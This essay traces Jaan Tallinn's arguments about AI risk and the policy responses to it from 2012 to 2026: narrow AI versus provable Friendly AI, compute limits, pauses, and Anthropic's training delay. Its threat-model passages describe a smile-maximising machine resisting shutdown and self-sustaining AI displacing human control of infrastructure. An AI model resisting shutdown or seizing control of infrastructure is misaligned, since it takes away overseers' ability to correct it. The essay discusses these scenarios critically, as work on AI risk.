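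A commenter on her post replied that intelligence doesn't determine goals, a claim philosophers call the orthogonality thesis. Human values come from evolution, culture and experience, and a machine with a different history could value different things. He gave the familiar example of a program that runs a paperclip factory and then becomes vastly more capable while its goal stays the same. It would understand physics and people well, but would turn the Earth into paperclip factories because its goal gives human life no value. He also pointed out that cockroaches exist, even though a cockroach is in effect a device for making more cockroaches, which is no less absurd a purpose.

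Hossenfelder answered that a clever paperclip machine would realise how much it depended on its environment, and that diversity makes an environment more resilient. She added that the machine would eventually need a science programme to reach other planets, and would develop something like a culture as a by-product. Another commenter, Alexander, objected that human science needs diversity because human thinkers are biased, but a perfectly rational agent could simply pursue the most efficient strategy.

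Hossenfelder may well be right that diversity is useful, but her answer doesn't protect people. At most it gives the machine a reason to keep whatever variety serves its purpose, and that variety could consist entirely of different paperclip machines. The commenter's argument is also incomplete, because it shows only that a very intelligent machine with terrible goals is possible, not that developers who are trying to avoid building one would be likely to build it.

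In Tallinn's own example, developers do try to make a superintelligence that keeps people happy, but it measures happiness by counting smiles. The easiest way to get a high count, he told Moses, would be to sedate everyone and fix their faces in a smile. He thought this could be worse than extinction, because people would be alive but would no longer control the future. The gorillas suffer because people gave their interests little weight. This machine would do harm even though human happiness was its only goal, because it would measure happiness badly. More intelligence wouldn't correct the mistake, since a cleverer machine would only find a more efficient way to produce smiles.

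### No second version

Engineers normally deal with mistakes like this by building a first version, seeing what goes wrong and improving it. Tallinn argued that they can't do this with a superintelligence. They would have to turn off the first version to replace it, and a machine smarter than them might not let them.

He didn't explain why the machine would object, but the smile example suggests a reason. Switching the machine off would lead to fewer smiles, so a machine with the goal of maximizing smiles would try to prevent it, even without a survival instinct. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal that a machine can pursue only while it is running.

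The claim is much stronger for a superintelligence than for earlier systems. Developers replace weaker models all the time, and they can look for signs of resistance while they can still switch a model off. This helps only if what they learn still applies to the stronger system, and it helps less if AI does more of the building. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* accepts that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control.

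### Self-sustaining AI

By 2026 Tallinn was describing the danger in a new way. He told Hsu that the world might be heading for self-sustaining AI, which can build its own infrastructure and improve itself without help from people. He said people can still shut AI down because it can't yet maintain the infrastructure it runs on. He compared the situation once it can to COVID, which is still spreading despite people's efforts to stop it.

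Tallinn asked listeners to imagine an AI company that keeps automating its own work. It replaces more and more of its staff, and eventually its chief executive, until it has no people left and goes on developing AI as before. Nobody has to decide to hand over control, because at each stage competition rewards the company for removing its slowest workers. The rest of the economy could follow, with robots building data centres and later guarding them. Data centres would compete with farms for land and win, since AI has no use for food. A sufficiently capable AI might not need an economy at all. Tallinn said that grass grows without one, and that people don't trade with ants or rabbits.

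This version holds up better against Vinding than the 2012 argument does, because it needs no sudden explosion and treats the economy as how machines take over, where Vinding sees a brake. But a company without staff would still be far from self-sustaining, because it would depend on chip factories and power stations where people work. Tallinn said that a self-improving company was in some ways "all you need", which is too hasty, because automation would have to spread through all of the company's suppliers before people lost the ability to stop it. He was more careful about the wider scenario, in which the economy turns to serving AI. He called it probably not very likely because it includes too many steps.

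In 2011, Hossenfelder suggested making AI dependent on humans, as humans are on bacteria. She expected intelligent machines to find a way around this eventually, but thought it would give people more time. She also wrote that living things were still far ahead of robots at sustaining themselves. In his 2026 argument, Tallinn accepts that this dependence protects people, but worries that companies have a financial reason to remove it.

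He also told Hsu that the first dangerous system might be weaker than a superintelligence that nobody can resist. It might be barely able to sustain itself or do massive damage, but still be tempted to try. That leaves more room for correction than he allowed in 2012. If such a system tried and failed, its developers could turn it off and build a second version, though the attempt might already have done a great deal of harm.

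## Proving AGI safe or keeping AI narrow

The two remedies in the abstract that Price circulated are proving that the intelligence explosion will go well for humanity and keeping AIs within narrow domains. Tallinn preferred the second as "more pragmatic".

### Friendly AI

In Vancouver five months earlier, Tallinn had named Yudkowsky's Friendly AI programme as the alternative to keeping AI narrow, but he described it as "collaboration" and didn't mention a proof. The Sydney wording is closer to Yudkowsky's idea of an AGI whose goals people can show in advance to be good for humans.

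A proof matters because an AGI might redesign itself many times. If each redesign has a 99 per cent chance of leaving the machine's goals intact, the chance that they survive 100 redesigns is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Even at 99.9 per cent per redesign, the machine has nearly a one-in-ten chance of losing them. Tests can't easily establish much higher reliability than that, but a proof could cover every redesign at once.

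But a proof applies only to the goals that somebody wrote down. The smile-counting machine from Tallinn's interview could have a flawless proof that it would maximise smiles forever. Friendly AI therefore needs a good goal as well as a way to preserve it. In Palladium's *'We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power'* (2019), Tallinn suggested programming the machine to work out what people want, which would spare developers from settling most of moral philosophy first. They would still have to keep the machine from drifting off its initial course and specify what counts as working out the answer correctly.

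The companies closest to AGI in 2026 have no such proof. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), accepts that nobody can reduce the risks to zero but thinks the right choices can make them "very small". The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is less optimistic. In its response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) expects it to take more than a year or two to become highly confident about how to align a superintelligence.

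### The practical safety protocol

Tallinn wanted a co-ordinated effort to "establish and enforce" a protocol that would stop AI developers from producing AGI by accident. Neither the Sydney nor the Vancouver abstract gives any of the protocol's rules, names an enforcer, or explains how an inspector would recognise a system that had become too general. Loveless reports that Tallinn hoped for a policy to regulate against such accidents, so he probably had governments in mind.

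He also doesn't say why narrow limits are more pragmatic. A plausible reason is that every working AI in 2012 was already narrow, so developers could follow the protocol and carry on much as they were. Friendly AI would have required them to solve a problem that nobody knew how to solve, and to do so before anyone built an AGI.

Keeping AI narrow looks less pragmatic over a longer period. Researchers would need to find a safety proof only once, and other developers could then use it. A ban on general systems has to bind every developer for as long as AGI remains dangerous, and a single failure could be enough to cause a disaster. Friendly AI shares some of this problem, because a careful team's proof does little good if a careless team finishes first. Both approaches therefore require someone to restrain careless teams.

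### AGI by accident

According to Loveless, Tallinn expected AGI to emerge by accident, from a bug in an AI program. She also reports his estimate that about 300 people in the world might be able to create an AGI, but doesn't explain where the number came from. If it was right, the protocol could have worked like a professional code among people who mostly knew of each other.

When Tallinn spoke of a bug, he may have meant something like a program that turns out to be far more capable than its author intended. A literal bug is less plausible, because programming errors nearly always make software worse and are extremely unlikely to produce general intelligence.

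Large companies then set out to build AGI on purpose. By 2019 Tallinn was calling OpenAI and DeepMind the leading AGI developers. In April 2026 he told Hsu that the world was spending roughly $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, including energy, and less than $1 billion on safety. The number of people involved has also grown. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. That is more than four times Tallinn's 300, though few of them could build a frontier model without their employer's computers.

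Tallinn's worry about accidents was still partly right. General ability came from training very large models on a lot of text, and no programmer wrote the part that reasons. In his Palladium interview, Tallinn compared this kind of process to evolution, which also applied vast computation to a simple procedure. He told Hsu that developers grow AI instead of building it, and find out afterwards what they have grown. The companies wanted a general system, but they didn't choose all of its abilities or know in advance what they would be.

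A protocol against accidents would therefore not have covered the main route to AGI, because it was based on the assumption that developers didn't want to build it. Tests for unexpected abilities are still useful to a company that does want to build AGI, if it will act on the results.

### Where narrow AI ends

In the Sydney abstract, Tallinn assumes that a narrow AI can't replace people as the driver of technological progress. His own argument in the Moses interview makes programming a counterexample, because a system that only wrote and tested software would still be narrow by most standards. A useful limit would have to depend on how the system can affect technology rather than on how many subjects it covers.

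Tallinn described a further difficulty in 2021, when he commented on a debate between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo. He summarised Yudkowsky's view as a "pit of generality", where a system that gets close enough to the edge is bound to improve catastrophically. Yudkowsky thought the edge was probably not far above human ability and might be below it. In Tallinn's summary, a system could go over the edge without improving itself if its developers ran a larger version of an ordinary training experiment. Tallinn doubted that the edge could be perfectly sharp, since humans seem to have ended up right beside it.

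If the pit exists, a safety protocol has to keep developers away from an edge they can't see, and nobody knows how to set the margin. If it doesn't exist and general ability arrives gradually, developers should get more warning but will have no natural place to stop.

By 2019 Tallinn also thought the first dangerous system might not be an AGI. He told Palladium that taking over the world probably doesn't require full generality, and he recommended the novel *Avogadro Corp*, in which an AI of uncertain generality gains military power by intercepting and rewriting people's emails. On this view, keeping AI narrow is a weaker guarantee of safety than it seemed in the Sydney lecture.

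Enforcers would need something they could measure. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits based partly on how well a model predicts text. *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) reports an objection from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. This score, called "pretraining loss", is measured before the later training that teaches skills such as coding. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902, where lower is better), although o3 was much stronger at mathematics. A cap on loss could also push companies towards more of the later training, which Kaplan thinks may be riskier. His objection is sound and his example uses a competitor's figures, though he works for a company that the cap would restrict.

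Another possibility is to allow an AI general knowledge but forbid it to act independently. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed this in 2025 under the name "Scientist AI". His system would explain the world and estimate how likely things are, but have no goals and take no actions. The writer Gwern Branwen had objected to such plans as early as 2016, arguing that companies would turn these tools into agents because agents are more useful. This might not take much work, since a simple program could repeatedly query the system for the action that would best achieve some goal and then carry it out. The coding agents of 2026 are evidence that Branwen was right about the commercial incentive, though governments sometimes ban profitable products.

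Amodei's essay comes closer to Tallinn's concern with who drives progress when it proposes limiting one use of AI. Amodei wants a line somewhere between the routine help that AI already gives its developers and full recursive self-improvement. He suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve future ones. Tallinn's protocol was supposed to keep AIs from having the ability to improve future models, whereas Amodei would only delay its use.

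The delay would be fairly short, because researchers would keep working during each wait with the previous AI system, which would be only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the proposal through the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. Lifland gets similar results from the project's own modelling, so his figures aren't independent confirmation.

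Tallinn has some grounds for thinking people can enforce limits at all. He reminded Hsu that companies could have made money from human cloning but haven't, and that deliberate effort has restricted the spread of nuclear weapons. He admitted these were in some ways easier cases. The market for clones was always small, and a bomb needs rare material that inspectors can look for.

### From a box to a moratorium

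Less than three weeks after the Sydney lecture, Price and Tallinn discussed containment in an article for general readers, CSER's *AI — Can we keep it in the box?* (2012). They compared AI to a suspicious package, except that people have some say over what is inside. Keeping a machine in a box restricts what it can reach, however capable it is, whereas keeping it narrow limits the capability itself.

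By 2019 Tallinn had identified large concentrations of computing power as something AI inspectors could look for. He told Palladium that algorithms are hard to police, but that satellites can detect these concentrations by how much energy they use. He wanted governments to prepare to regulate computing power as they regulate nuclear materials, though he said he wasn't asking them to start yet. He saw less urgency then, with a median estimate for AGI in the 2040s. In 2026 he told Hsu's programme that AGI was probably years away, not decades.

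Computing power may also be a less reliable measure than it looked in 2019. Lawmakers have used a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations to identify the most powerful models, but according to Dina, Kaplan says that most of the Claude models released in 2026 needed less. As developers learn to get more from the same chips, a fixed threshold covers fewer of the systems it was meant to cover.

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He told Hsu that the institute wanted to give society time to react to ChatGPT, and that after some internal debate it chose a short deadline partly to make it obvious that no pause would happen without government intervention. The pause didn't happen, which fits his explanation, but he gave it three years after the letter, when he knew the outcome.

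The institute's 2025 statement called for a ban of no fixed length on developing superintelligence, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. This is close to the "prove it first" remedy from the Sydney lecture, with scientific consensus in place of proof.

By April 2026 Tallinn had a more political explanation of why nobody was slowing down. He described four players to Hsu:

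- The AI companies have little freedom, because they need to release the best model as quickly as possible to keep money coming in.
- The US government is the most powerful of the four, but it depends on those companies for its economic advantage.
- The Chinese government says sensible things about safety, though Tallinn doesn't know what lies behind them.
- The rest of the world has most of the people and resources, and is "asleep at the wheel".

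Tallinn thought a company that slowed down alone would only drop out of the race. But he was encouraged that Anthropic had held back the release of its Mythos model, and hoped this would reduce the pressure on everyone else. The two views are compatible if a company falls behind when it stops developing its next model, while withholding a finished one gives rivals less reason to hurry because nobody has released anything better.

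Tallinn also told Hsu that lobbying for regulation had made little progress with the current US administration, so he was trying to build public demand for it. His latest position, from a BBC interview in December 2026 that Dina reports, is his most drastic. He said he expected extinction within a few years if people don't keep AI under control, and called for a halt to training, though companies could go on using their existing models. This proposal abandons any attempt to separate narrow systems from general ones and stops development at the present level, which would be easier to define. The Brussels Times' *Skype co-founder fears human exctinction due to AI* (2026) adds that he thinks governments are more aware of the risks but have done little about them. He welcomed the Trump administration's decision to block the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models.

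### An investor in the race

Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first funding round. He said on Hsu's programme that he turned down a seat on Anthropic's board because it would have been a conflict of interest and interfered with his work at the Future of Life Institute. He sees his role as helping good things happen, and doesn't think he can make a company do something it doesn't want to. He had no direct part in the decision to hold back Mythos.

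He seems to back these companies because of who works there, reasoning that if somebody is going to build AGI, it is better that the builders are worried about it. In 2019 he vouched for the safety staff at DeepMind and OpenAI, and contrasted them with Google Brain, another AI laboratory, which by his account had no safety researchers.

Tallinn's investment in Anthropic has also made him a billionaire, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026). Hsu mentioned a stake of about $10 billion, but that figure was an AI's guess, and Hsu warned it could be totally wrong.

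DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis, once planned to build a comfortable lead and then use it to stop and work on safety. Tallinn told Hsu's programme that this plan failed once OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had joined the race and nobody had a comfortable lead any more. Tallinn had helped fund one of those competitors, so his own account of the race supports a serious objection to what he did.

Amodei defends Anthropic by describing a "race to the top". When people join the company because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies often take more interest in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic also races to superintelligence in order to lead on safety, which encourages others to do the same. He adds that a company in second place can still set an example, which Amodei admits.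 Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes Anthropic as a $1 trillion public company that is losing some of the allies who helped create it.

Other critics suspect that the warnings are self-serving. Dina cites the BBC's summary of two complaints, that the biggest developers want rules to protect their lead and that frightening predictions advertise the product. Tallinn would probably lose money if training were halted, which counts against the idea that he is advertising. But if current models stayed on sale, a halt would also preserve the current ranking, in which Anthropic is at or near the top.

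### Anthropic's training delay

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. Anthropic and OpenAI had recently paused training, and Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry credited the pauses to the employees' statement.

Amodei announced a further delay on 30 November, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights better against theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

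Lifland answered the next day that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, a figure he thought was slightly too low. That is about one day for every 14 to 21 days of delay. The effect is small because Anthropic stopped one stage of training but kept its research going, so most of the work that leads to better models continued.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into better ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept this policy throughout the period of rapid progress. The mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He had compared the industry to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's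 first essay to a proposal to slow down to 50 km/h, but after the second essay he changed the proposed speed to 85 km/h.

Lifland's figure of two to three days measures only the change in timing, and Amodei wanted the time for better security and alignment. If that work succeeds, it could reduce the risk from the next model even though the model arrives on almost the same date. Anthropic also gave up six weeks of pretraining without a law requiring it, which is evidence against Tallinn's claim that companies have almost no freedom.

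But it is far from what Tallinn or Lifland wants. Amodei still considers a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If so, they could not slow down for many years without losing their lead, unless they reached an agreement with China.
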